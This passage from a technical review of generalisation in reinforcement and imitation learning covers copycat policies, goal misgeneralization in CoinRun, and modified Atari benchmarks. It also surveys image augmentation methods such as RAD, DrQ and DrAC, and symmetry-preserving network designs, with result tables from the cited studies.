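The experiments with the previous action are controlled comparisons of encodings, and the encoding with less information performed better. But a designer cannot always remove the harmful input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that receive a series of past observations, from which the previous action can be inferred. Removing the history would remove this cue, but also useful information such as how fast other cars are moving.

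De Haan and colleagues propose a way to find which inputs a policy should ignore. They train one policy with randomly chosen inputs masked, then run it with different masks and favour those that earn the highest returns. In both control tasks, the method identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. The trial runs are needed because many different masks can fit the demonstrations well.

The method also depends on the encoding. In one control task, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the list of inputs, so that each number became a mixture of the originals. The rotation lost no information, but masking one number no longer removed just one cue. The average return fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it consulted the expert instead.

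A more recent remedy, *GABRIL* (2025), uses recordings of where people look to guide what a policy attends to. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless an expert is available to correct the policy as it runs. In one form, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. None of the specific fixes has been shown to work on another form.

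### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also read its surroundings well enough to act competently but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

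"Go to the end" could mean "go right" or "go to the wall", so researchers made the wall passable to separate the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so the policy was not aiming for the wall. However, the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of the coin made no detectable difference.

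Related experiments separated other cues that had appeared together in training. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. In another, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which shows that it relied more on colour than on shape.

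More varied training levels reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results in CoinRun. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) instead describes an agent that keeps learning on the test levels without receiving rewards, so its generalisation is no longer zero-shot.

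### What another encoding could have done about the coin

Langosco and colleagues did not test other encodings, but we can infer what some of them could have achieved. Centring the view on the agent would hide its position in the level, but this would not help much because a policy can go right and avoid obstacles without knowing where it is. Adding the coin's position relative to the agent would make the coin easier to find, but going right would still succeed in every training level. The direction "right" is built into the actions, so the designer cannot remove it by deleting part of the observation.

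A more drastic re-encoding might work. Whenever the coin is to the agent's left, a program could mirror the view and swap left and right in the chosen action. The output "right" would then always move the agent horizontally towards the coin. But the program would have to locate the coin, so the designer would be supplying the goal the policy failed to learn.

The maze with the cheese is a better candidate for re-encoding because its misleading cue is a location. A small observation window that turned with the agent could hide which corner was the upper right, but it would often hide the cheese too. In the maze with the yellow line, removing colour would force the policy to use shape, and drawing every object as a square would force it to use colour. Either change would remove the ambiguity, but choosing between them requires knowing which feature matters. The training levels do not contain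 that information, so no general rule for encoding images can recover it.

### Easier versions of familiar games

A policy may fail on a changed game because the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues address this with HackAtari, the collection of modified games on which Derstroff and colleagues later tested relative coordinates. Most of its changes are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. To check this, Blüml and colleagues had people practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a modified version. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

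The study tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, all trained on the original games. The table gives scores for two of them, PPO and IMPALA, before and after a change.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes rearranged | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
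| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

The Pong result is particularly good evidence that the policy relies on a specific cue, the opponent's position. In the original game, the opponent follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. When the opponent is modified to stay visible but stop following the ball, the PPO policy starts to lose. Hiding the opponent would be a less precise test, since the policy might fail simply because it had never seen a screen with one paddle.

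Some policies also depended on exact positions. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right, a shift people often do not notice, reduced a deep Q-network's score from 4,173 to 475.

IMPALA did better than PPO in Pong and Freeway, which again shows that the observation alone does not determine which cues a policy uses. IMPALA's performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study.

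A policy's score can fall even when it wasn't relying on a misleading cue. One change to Kangaroo removes the monkeys and falling coconuts, and PPO's score drops from 13,525 to 0. But players earn points by punching monkeys, so the change also removes a source of reward. The result is consistent with the policy having learned to fight instead of rescuing the young kangaroo, but it provides little evidence about how the policy read the screen.

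Changing the encoding helped with some of these failures. The PPO policies in the table received greyscale images, yet recolouring a single figure ruined their play, presumably because it changed the figure's brightness. Blüml and colleagues also tested the binary masks from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which show objects' positions but not their colours. The masks removed the dependence on colour, and the Breakout score barely changed, from 259 to 256, when the paddle and ball turned red. But the Freeway policy still depended on moving traffic, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

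A follow-up in October 2026 found the same weakness under a wider range of modifications. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers could change their rules and graphics directly, and tested PPO policies on 15 of them. Scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications. In several games, replacing the pictures of objects made image-based policies fail, even though gameplay was unchanged. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, and recommend reporting these separately from changes in appearance.

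A policy that relies on the opponent's paddle might not have learned to follow the ball with a different encoding either. It might have found another shortcut, as the policies with binary masks apparently did in Freeway. Researchers can find out only by training new policies with the other encoding and repeating the test, as Derstroff and colleagues did for relative and absolute coordinates. The rewritten games make such comparisons much faster. They provide both images and object lists, and Delfosse and colleagues can train a policy for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour from images, or under 17 minutes from object lists.

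## Experiments with random crops, shifts and rotations during training

Training on images with fixed framing doesn't teach a policy to handle changes in framing. Geometric augmentation adds such changes by randomly shifting, cropping, flipping or rotating the training images. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used small convolutional networks without pretraining.

### Three ways to train on altered images

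The simplest method is RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data). Laskin and colleagues alter each batch of images just before training on it and leave the algorithm unchanged. Wherever the algorithm would have used an observation s, it uses the altered version f(s, ν), where ν again stands for the random parameters. Policies often receive a stack of consecutive frames, which provides information about speed. RAD alters every frame in a stack in the same way so that stationary objects don't appear to jump.

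*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* introduces DrQ, or data-regularised Q, for algorithms that learn Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. These algorithms train the network towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The network itself estimates that value. DrQ assumes that a shift does not change it, so that Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a), and averages over several shifts in two places. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is

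y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ),

where the sum runs over K shifted copies of the next observation and a′ₖ is the policy's action for copy k. Training then reduces the average error over M shifted copies of the current observation:

(1/M) Σₘ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)².

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network assigns values of 48 and 52 to two shifted copies of the next state. Averaging these values gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. With a single copy, the target would be 48.52 or 52.48, depending on the shift. If K and M are both 1, DrQ is the same as RAD, apart from the choice of alteration and settings.

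The third method is DrAC, or data-regularised actor-critic. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for algorithms such as PPO, which learn a policy π and a value function V(s). The PPO objective, J_PPO, uses only the original images. The altered images enter through two penalties,

G_π = KL[π(·|s) ‖ π(·|f(s, ν))] and G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²,

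and training maximises J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V), with α = 0.1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are equal. If a policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 on the original image, but the other way round on a shifted copy, the first penalty is about 0.83. The penalties adjust only the response to the altered image, so the response to the original serves as the target.

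### Why altered images distort the PPO objective

PPO collects a batch of experience and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that gathered the data. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each action's advantage by the ratio

π(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

which is 1 before the first update. It also removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

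RAD changes the ratio to π(a|f(s, ν)) / π_old(a|s), so the numerator uses the augmented image and the denominator uses the original. Suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.2 on the original image and 0.8 on a shifted copy. The ratio is then 4 before training has changed the policy. If going right worked out well, PPO does not reinforce the action because the ratio is already above its limit. If it worked out badly, PPO discourages the action with four times the usual weight.

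Using the altered image in the denominator too would return the ratio to 1 at the start. Raileanu and colleagues argue that this is also incorrect, because the old policy chose its action in response to the original image. DrAC avoids the problem by keeping altered images out of the ratio.

The size of the problem depends on the alteration. On three Procgen games, Raileanu and colleagues tried greyscale images and random convolution, which recolours an image by passing it through a randomly weighted filter. RAD did much worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did as well or better. The two methods were much closer when each of Procgen's 16 games was given its best alteration. RAD then averaged 131% of PPO's score on unseen levels and DrAC 138%, each with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A well-chosen alteration probably changes the network's response less, which keeps the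 ratio nearer 1.

### How far a small shift reaches

DrQ's random shift can move an 84-by-84 image by −4 to 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible versions, including the original.

The 81 shifted versions of each image cover little of the shifted-grid problem. In an 84-pixel picture of a nine-by-nine grid, each cell is about 9.3 pixels wide, so a four-pixel shift is less than half a cell. If the agent and key are on row 3, all 81 versions still show them on row 3, and moving them to row 7 would take a shift of 37 pixels. The augmentation therefore teaches invariance only to small shifts. It can fill gaps between positions in the training data, because an object seen at pixels 20 and 28 will also appear everywhere from 16 to 32, but it extends the range by only four pixels at each end.

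Raileanu and colleagues use larger shifts on Procgen than DrQ does on its tasks. They pad a 64-by-64 image with 12 pixels on each side before cropping, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 versions and moves the picture by up to 19% of its width, compared with 5% for DrQ. They found that this worked much better on Procgen than Laskin and colleagues' crop. However, larger shifts push more of the scene out of the picture, which may remove an object the policy needs.

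A random shift of any size moves everything in the frame together, so it never produces a new arrangement of objects. Training with such shifts would not cover the change that Blüml and colleagues made to Space Invaders in 2025, when they moved only the shields by three pixels. It is better suited to the shifted frames that Derstroff and colleagues tested in 2026, on which a convolutional network lost most of its performance. That network had trained without augmentation, so the result shows that small shifts still address a real weakness, but not how much of it they would remove.

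### Faster learning in the training environment

The largest reported gains come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000. Laskin and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and does not need PPO's ratio. In Walker Walk, where a simulated two-legged body has to walk, the average score after 500,000 steps was 42 without augmentation and 918 with random crops.

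The table gives scores after 500,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The DrQ figures come from a separate study. In the last column, the policy received the body's joint positions and velocities instead of images.

| Task | Images, no augmentation | Images, RAD | Images, DrQ | Positions and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 192 | 947 | 938 | 923 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 419 | 863 | 868 | 848 |
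| Reacher Easy | 145 | 955 | 942 | 923 |
| Cheetah Run | 197 | 728 | 660 | 795 |
| Walker Walk | 42 | 918 | 921 | 948 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 312 | 974 | 963 | 974 |

Policies trained on augmented images did about as well as policies that received the state of the body directly, except in Cheetah Run. Laskin and colleagues found a similar match on 11 of 15 tasks. A large difference in scores between two encodings can therefore arise because one is harder to learn from, even if both contain enough information. These scores come from the training environment, so they measure only sample efficiency.

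A random crop hides a strip around the edge of the picture and moves the rest. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately by masking the strip while leaving everything else in place, and by moving the whole image around inside a larger empty frame. Moving the image produced most of the gain, while masking had little effect. In some tasks, placing the 100-by-100-pixel image in a 102-by-102 frame was enough, although this allows only nine positions.

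DrQ's extra averaging makes no obvious difference in the table, but the two studies used different settings. In the DrQ study, averaging over more copies of each image generally improved learning, especially on harder tasks such as Cheetah Run. The same study tested random shifts with small changes in brightness on 26 Atari games, using a deep Q-network, one copy of each image and only 100,000 steps of training. Scores improved in 24 of the games, and the median human-normalised score rose from 0.058 to 0.268, still far below the human level of 1.

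### Why shifts help a policy learn

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* presents evidence that random shifts reduce overfitting to the small amount of experience available early in training. The experiment varied the image encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture, using five versions with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Larger encoders did worse without augmentation, but all five did about equally well with random shifts.

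A second experiment increased the number of training updates per environment step from one to four, splitting the same number of samples among them. This worsened overfitting on some tasks without augmentation, but improved sample efficiency with DrQ. Shifted copies apparently let the algorithm reuse experience more often before the network begins to memorise it.

In Laskin and colleagues' study, policies trained without augmentation on Walker Walk scored 127 after 100,000 steps but only 42 after 500,000, which suggests that slow learning is only part of the problem.

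One plausible cause is instability in the value estimates. The network's estimates become part of its own training targets, so if an estimate depends on an accidental detail of the pixels, later training can reinforce the error. Averaging over shifted copies cancels some of this error. Averaging two copies would halve the variance if their errors were independent, but the copies come from the same frame and share most of their content, so the reduction is probably smaller.

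A network might also lose some of its ability to learn from new experience after fitting early targets too closely. The experiments with larger encoders and more frequent updates are compatible with either explanation. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require measuring how stable the value estimates are and testing how well a partly trained network can fit new targets.

Laskin and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image the encoders responded to most strongly. In Walker Walk, the encoder trained without augmentation responded mainly to the forward knee, while the one trained with random crops responded along the edges of the whole body. In Cheetah Run, the encoder trained without augmentation also responded to stars in the background. These maps suggest that crops helped the encoder represent more of the body, but they do not show how the policy used that representation.

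### Altering lists of numbers

Augmentation can also alter a list of features. Laskin and colleagues trained SAC on the positions and velocities of simulated bodies and tried three alterations. The first multiplied the whole list by one random factor, the second multiplied each number by its own random factor, and the third added random noise to each number.

For a simulated cheetah, the average return was 4,036 without augmentation, 4,554 with a common factor, 2,787 with separate factors and 2,222 with noise. For a one-legged hopper, noise reduced the return from 2,021 to 19. Laskin and colleagues suggest that a common factor works better because it preserves the signs of the numbers and their relative sizes. The evidence for this is weak because each average comes from four runs, the standard deviation for the cheetah with a common factor was 1,209, and separate factors did better for a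 simulated walker.

Moving a scene would add the same offset to every object's position and leave the velocities unchanged. None of these alterations does that, so the experiment does not show whether augmentation could replace relative coordinates.

### Results on unseen levels

To test transfer, Laskin and colleagues trained PPO for 20 million steps on three Procgen games, using the standard protocol with 200 training levels. In BigFish, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in Jumper the agent must find a carrot on a map. The table gives average test scores over three runs.

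| Alteration during training | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Left-right flip | 3.5 | 20.7 | 5.4 |
| Quarter turns | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Blanked-out patch | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Random colour changes | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

Random crops helped in BigFish and StarPilot but not in Jumper. Laskin and colleagues think Jumper is different because its new levels have new map layouts and the agent probably needs memory. In StarPilot, blanking out a patch worked as well as cropping, so the gain in that game may not depend on shifting the image.

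Augmentation partly made up for having fewer levels. In BigFish, policies trained on 100 levels with crops scored 5.4, while those trained on 200 levels without crops scored 4.3. In StarPilot, both groups scored 20.3.

These test scores do not show whether crops improved transfer or just made the games easier to learn. Raileanu and colleagues report scores on both the training and test levels after 25 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The table compares PPO without augmentation to DrAC with crops in eight games.

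| Game | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 → 13.1 | 4.0 → 8.7 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 → 38.0 | 24.7 → 29.5 |
| Plunder | 6.0 → 9.9 | 5.0 → 9.5 |
| Chaser | 4.9 → 7.1 | 5.0 → 5.7 |
| FruitBot | 29.1 → 29.4 | 26.7 → 28.2 |
| Heist | 7.1 → 6.8 | 2.4 → 4.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 → 8.3 | 5.7 → 6.6 |
| Leaper | 5.5 → 5.0 | 4.9 → 5.3 |

In BigFish and Plunder, scores on the training levels and the unseen test levels rose by similar amounts, so most of the gain could come from better learning. In StarPilot and Chaser, the training score rose more than the test score. Heist gives the clearest evidence of transfer, because its test score rose by two thirds while its training score fell slightly. Maze shows the same pattern, but its test gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

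Raileanu and colleagues chose the alteration that scored best on each game's test levels, so the results from these eight games are biased towards crops. Using crops in all 16 games avoids this bias, and the average score was 113% of PPO's on training levels and 133% on unseen levels, so crops improved transfer as well as learning.

*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) reports the same pattern with a different training method. Crops reduced the training score in Heist from 9.0 to 8.2 but raised the score on unseen levels from 4.1 to 5.9. In Maze, the training score barely changed and the score on unseen levels rose from 6.8 to 8.0.

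The two studies disagree about RAD. In Ko and Ok's experiments, RAD with crops scored only 28% as high as PPO on training levels and 46% as high on unseen ones. They attribute this to using the crop from Raileanu and colleagues instead of the original crop. But Raileanu and colleagues report that RAD worked well with their crop, for example raising the BigFish score on unseen levels from 4.0 to 9.9. The cause may be another implementation detail, so RAD's poor results in one study are weak evidence against crops in general.

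### Different alterations for different changes

Crops do little to prepare a policy for new colours. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with half of the game's visual themes, then tested them on 1,000 levels with the other themes. Random convolution, random colour changes and coloured patches all improved test performance more than crops did.

To measure the two kinds of transfer separately, Ko and Ok trained agents on 200 levels with a single background. They then tested the agents on the same levels with a different background, and on different levels with the same background. The table gives the scores obtained with their own training method, relative to PPO without augmentation.

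| Alteration during training | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop, six games | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Random convolution, seven games | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |

Crops helped with new levels but not with new backgrounds, and random convolution did the reverse. The two sets of games overlap only in Heist and Maze, so differences between the games could explain part of the contrast. Still, the pattern is consistent with each alteration mainly teaching the policy to ignore the kind of change it imitates. Averaging over all types of test could hide such a difference.

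### Turned pictures with unturned actions

Rotating an image can change which action is correct, whereas shifting it does not change the directions in it. Suppose the training images show a key equally often above, below, to the left and to the right of the agent, and the recorded action always moves towards it. RAD then randomly rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees but leaves the action unchanged, so images with the key above the agent are paired equally often with "up", "down", "left" and "right". A policy fits these examples best by ignoring the key's direction, unless another detail reveals how far the image has been rotated. A random left-right flip mixes up left and right in the same way but does not affect up and down.

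This probably explains why quarter turns reduced the BigFish score from 4.3 to 1.5. DrAC does not solve the problem, because its penalty trains the policy to give the original and the turned picture the same action probabilities. Transforming the action along with the picture would fix this, because the policy would then learn equivariance instead of invariance.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* also tested rotations of at most five degrees, and shifts still worked best on the control tasks. Rotations that small barely change any direction, so wrong actions do not explain every advantage of shifts over rotations. The bodies in those tasks move under gravity, so even a small tilt makes the picture misleading.

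Rotation can help when actions are relative to the agent. In the Procgen game CaveFlyer, the player turns a spaceship and moves it forwards or backwards along its heading, so the same action is usually still correct after the whole picture is rotated. In Raileanu and colleagues' experiments, rotation was the best alteration for this game. DrAC with rotation raised the score on unseen levels from 5.1 to 6.3, but RAD with rotation gave no improvement.

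### Random crops in agent-centred views

In an agent-centred view, a random shift moves the agent away from the centre, and the policy has to find it again. Ko and Ok therefore left games with agent-centred views out of their crop experiments as a precaution, without measuring the harm.

Other results are consistent with their concern. Ko and Ok tested colour changes but not crops in CoinRun, Jumper, Ninja, Climber and FruitBot. Raileanu and colleagues tried eight alterations in each of these games, and a colour change worked best in all but FruitBot, where crops worked best. Laskin and colleagues found colour changes more useful than crops in a CoinRun experiment where the agent was also always in the centre of the picture. But that experiment tested new visual themes, which would favour colour changes whatever the view.

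A cleaner test would train policies on the same game with either a fixed or an agent-centred view, each with and without random shifts. If the agent-centred view and random shifts provide the same invariance, shifts should help less with that view. Altmann and colleagues' comparison on small grids did not include this combination.

### Choosing an alteration for each game

Raileanu and colleagues found that no single augmentation was best in every Procgen game. Crops were best in nine games, colour changes in five, flips in BossFight and rotation in CaveFlyer. Even the best augmentation did not always help. In BossFight, DrAC with flips scored 7.5 on unseen levels, compared with 7.7 for PPO without augmentation.

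The best image alteration is hard to guess from the type of game. Ninja and Jumper look similar, but random colour changes worked best in Ninja and random convolution worked best in Jumper. A 2022 survey by Ma and colleagues similarly found that crops are among the most effective alterations for sample efficiency, but that the gain in generalisation depends heavily on which alteration is used.

Raileanu and colleagues automated the choice with a method called upper confidence bound (UCB). Before update t, it picks the alteration f with the highest value of

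Q(f) + c√(log t / N(f)),

where Q(f) is the average return after recent updates that used f, and N(f) is how many times the method has chosen it. The second term is large for alterations it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them. The constant c controls how much it explores.

Averaged over all 16 games, choosing alterations at random gave 103% of PPO's score on unseen levels, using crops in every game gave 133%, and choosing them with UCB gave 140%. UCB did as well as using the best alteration for each game from the start, which gave 138%. But in Ninja, UCB took about 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour changes.

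UCB scores alterations by the return on training levels, which does not always predict transfer. In Heist, crops slightly reduced the training score but greatly improved the score on unseen levels, so a method that used only training return could reject them.

### When to use augmentation

Ko and Ok separate learning the game from learning the invariance. They save a copy of the policy, then train the current policy to respond to each original image, and to altered versions of it, as the copy responds to the original. DrAC's penalty would be zero for a policy that responded to every image in the same way. Ko and Ok's method rules this out because the policy must also keep its old responses to the original images. The method can be applied at intervals throughout training or once, after PPO has finished.

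The best time to apply an alteration during training depends on whether it helps the policy learn. In Chaser, crops improved the training score, and using them throughout worked best. In Heist, crops slightly interfered with training, but adding them for the last 5 million of 25 million steps quickly improved performance on unseen levels.

Using crops only for the first 5 million steps had a less lasting effect. In Chaser, the policy's responses to original and cropped images grew further apart after the crops stopped. In Heist, the score on unseen levels stopped rising. Ko and Ok contrast this with supervised learning, where previous research found that augmenting only early in training can be enough. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing the data it collects, so later training can undo an invariance it has learned.

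Colour changes lost little of their benefit, and sometimes worked better, when they were added only after training. When Ko and Ok added random convolution after training, policies scored 2.11 times as much as PPO on new backgrounds, compared with 1.92 times when they used it throughout. Adding it afterwards also preserved 98% of PPO's training score instead of 88%, and reduced the computing time from 18 hours to 7. Crops, however, raised the score on new levels across six games by only 9% when added afterwards, compared with 80% when used throughout. Much of the benefit of crops therefore comes from how they affect learning and is lost when they are added later.

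Late augmentation also limits the damage from a bad choice of augmentation. As an extreme test, Ko and Ok replaced images with black ones, which contain nothing useful for the policy to respond to. In Chaser, PPO without augmentation had a training score of 5.6. DrAC, which used the black images during training, scored 1.5. When the black images were used only after training, the score was 5.1.

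## Networks with symmetry built in, compared with re-encoding and augmentation

Random shifts help convolutional networks, even though a convolutional layer already applies the same filters everywhere in the image, because of the layers that come after the convolutions. A designer can change those layers, or the filters themselves, to give a network a symmetry before training begins, without re-encoding the input or altering the training images.

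### Flattening and average pooling

To choose an action, a convolutional network usually flattens its maps of filter responses into one long list of values and passes the list to a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. This layer can hold most of the network's weights. Impala-CNN, a 15-layer network common in research on games, turns a 64-by-64 image into 32 maps of 8 by 8 values. Flattening these maps gives 2,048 numbers, and connecting each number to 256 units takes 524,288 weights, about 84% of the network's total.

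*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaces flattening with global average pooling, which keeps only the average of each feature map. If a map has a single response, its average is the same wherever that response lies, so the policy no longer receives the key's position on the screen. It can still use the key's position relative to the agent, because deeper filters cover larger regions and one of them can respond to "key to the right of the agent".

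The resulting invariance is approximate. The network downsamples its feature maps three times, so a shift of one pixel can change which values it keeps. It also pads the edges of the image with zeros, which can reveal absolute position.

Across all 16 Procgen games, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher than Impala-CNN on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. At equal width, the two networks scored similarly on the 200 training levels, so most of the gain was in transfer. In a harder setting with 1,000 training levels, pooling improved both training and test scores.

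Trumpp and colleagues also measured sensitivity to shifts in BigFish by moving all the characters together across a stationary background. The action probabilities changed substantially with flattening but much less with average pooling. Average pooling also makes the network smaller, which could itself reduce overfitting. But max pooling, which keeps the maximum of each map instead of the average, makes the network just as small and reduced the sensitivity less.

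Pooling helped most in games where the view does not follow the agent. Flattening had an advantage only in CoinRun and Ninja, which both keep the agent in the centre of the view, and mainly early in training. This makes sense because in a centred view, a position in the image is already a position relative to the agent, which averaging discards. However, flattening had no advantage in CaveFlyer, which is also centred, and pooling finished ahead in the harder versions of the centred games.

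### Sharing weights across rotations

An ordinary convolutional layer shares weights between positions but not between orientations. An equivariant network can share them between orientations too.

Suppose a layer receives four numbers, which indicate whether the key is above, to the right of, below or to the left of the agent, and outputs a score for each of four moves. Without any sharing, it has 4 × 4 = 16 weights. A clockwise quarter turn changes "key above" to "key right" and "move up" to "move right". For the layer to be equivariant, the weight connecting the first pair must equal the weight connecting the second, and likewise for every other combination. Only four different weights remain:

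| | Key above | Key right | Key below | Key left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up | a | d | c | b |
| Move right | b | a | d | c |
| Move down | c | b | a | d |
| Move left | d | c | b | a |

If the key is above the agent in every training example, training raises a, and the policy also learns to go right when the key is on the right. With 16 separate weights, it would learn nothing about the other three directions.

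For images, the layer applies each filter in four orientations, so a three-by-three edge detector produces four maps from the same nine weights. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and shifts the order of the four maps by one place in a cycle. Later layers preserve this pattern, and the last layer converts it into action scores that shift in the same way.

Working out which weights must be equal is laborious for larger networks, so van der Pol and colleagues automated it. They take any weight matrix W and average it over the group,

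S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where |G| is the number of transformations and the sum runs over all of them. In the example, this replaces each weight with the average of the four that must be equal. Applying the formula to many random matrices gives a set of permitted patterns, and training only has to learn how much of each pattern to use.

An equivariant network learned faster than an ordinary convolutional network on a wrap-around grid where the agent has to catch moving prey. The view was already centred on the agent, so the encoding handled shifts and the network handled quarter turns. Networks with built-in reflection symmetry also learned faster in CartPole and Pong, but the difference was much smaller in Breakout.

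In Pong, the equivariant network also learned faster than two forms of augmentation. One randomly mirrored the image and the action together. The other ran an ordinary network on both the image and its mirror image, mirrored the second output back, and averaged the two. This average is also exactly equivariant, so exact equivariance alone cannot explain the equivariant network's advantage. Van der Pol and colleagues attribute the advantage to weight sharing inside the network. The way they constructed the weights may also have contributed, because in CartPole and Pong, networks built only from patterns that violate the symmetry learned faster than networks built from random patterns, a result they call curious.

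### Rotations in robot manipulation

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to simulated robot arms. SO(2) is the group of all rotations in a plane, which they approximated with four or eight evenly spaced rotations. The policy received a depth image taken from above, centred on the gripper but not rotated with it. When the image rotated, the horizontal part of the arm's movement rotated with it, while the commands for height, grip and twist stayed the same.

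On four difficult tasks, including stacking blocks and picking up a block from a corner, the equivariant network did best and was the only one to solve three of them. The other methods included RAD with crops and DrQ with shifts, and every method also trained on four rotated copies of each new experience, with the actions rotated to match. In another experiment, RAD and DrQ used rotations instead of crops and shifts, but still did worse than the equivariant network. In these tasks, training on rotated examples did not work as well as sharing weights, although each result is an average of only four runs.

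All of this concerns sample efficiency. To test transfer, Wang and colleagues trained policies with the objects always in one orientation and tested them with random orientations. Only the equivariant policy succeeded. This shows that the equivariance guarantee holds in practice, but not that equivariant networks transfer better than augmented ones, because the researchers turned off rotation augmentation. When they kept the orientation fixed in testing as well, the equivariant network's advantage shrank.

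### Relative actions and symmetric encoders

Many newer robot policies are diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations. They start with a random sequence of actions and remove the noise in steps, guided by the camera images. In *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*, Wang, Hart and colleagues (2024) made the whole network equivariant and raised the average success rate on 12 simulated tasks by 21.9 percentage points.

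Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, asked how much of this gain simpler changes could achieve. The first change was to re-encode the actions from absolute to relative. An absolute action gives the gripper's next pose (its position and orientation) in the room's coordinates, while a relative action gives it in the gripper's current frame. If T is the current pose and A the relative action, the gripper moves to TA. If the whole scene, including the gripper, moves by g, then T becomes gT and the same relative action leads to gTA, which is the original target moved by g.

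A camera on the gripper records the same image before and after such a move. A policy that uses only this image and relative actions is therefore equivariant, whatever network it contains. The guide's policies also received the gripper's pose in the room, so they were no longer guaranteed to be equivariant. Removing the pose reduced success from 72.0% to 64.7% in one task and from 16.0% to 14.7% in another, because the pose is also useful information.

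The second change was to the image encoder. One version used an encoder with rotational symmetry built in. Another took an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, ran it on eight rotated copies of the image, undid each rotation in the output and averaged the results. This method, called frame averaging, makes an existing network symmetric without changing its layers.

The table gives average success over the 12 tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and three training runs.

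| Cameras | Actions | Network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist and external | Absolute | Ordinary | 42.0% |
| Wrist and external | Relative | Ordinary | 49.4% |
| Wrist | Absolute | Ordinary | 40.8% |
| Wrist | Relative | Ordinary | 46.7% |
| Wrist | Relative | Equivariant encoder | 55.8% |
| Wrist | Relative | Pretrained encoder | 57.3% |
| Wrist | Relative | Pretrained encoder, frame averaging | 61.4% |
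| Wrist and external | Relative | Pretrained encoder, frame averaging | 64.9% |
| Wrist and external | Absolute | Fully equivariant | 53.7% |
| Four depth cameras | Absolute | Fully equivariant | 63.9% |

Relative actions added 6 to 7 points, a large gain for a change of coordinates. But the theory does not fully predict which encodings work. Expressing each action relative to the previous one has the same guarantee, yet when Wang and colleagues tried it, success fell to 37.9%, below the result with absolute actions. They suspect a list of small steps gives the denoising network too little information about the whole movement.

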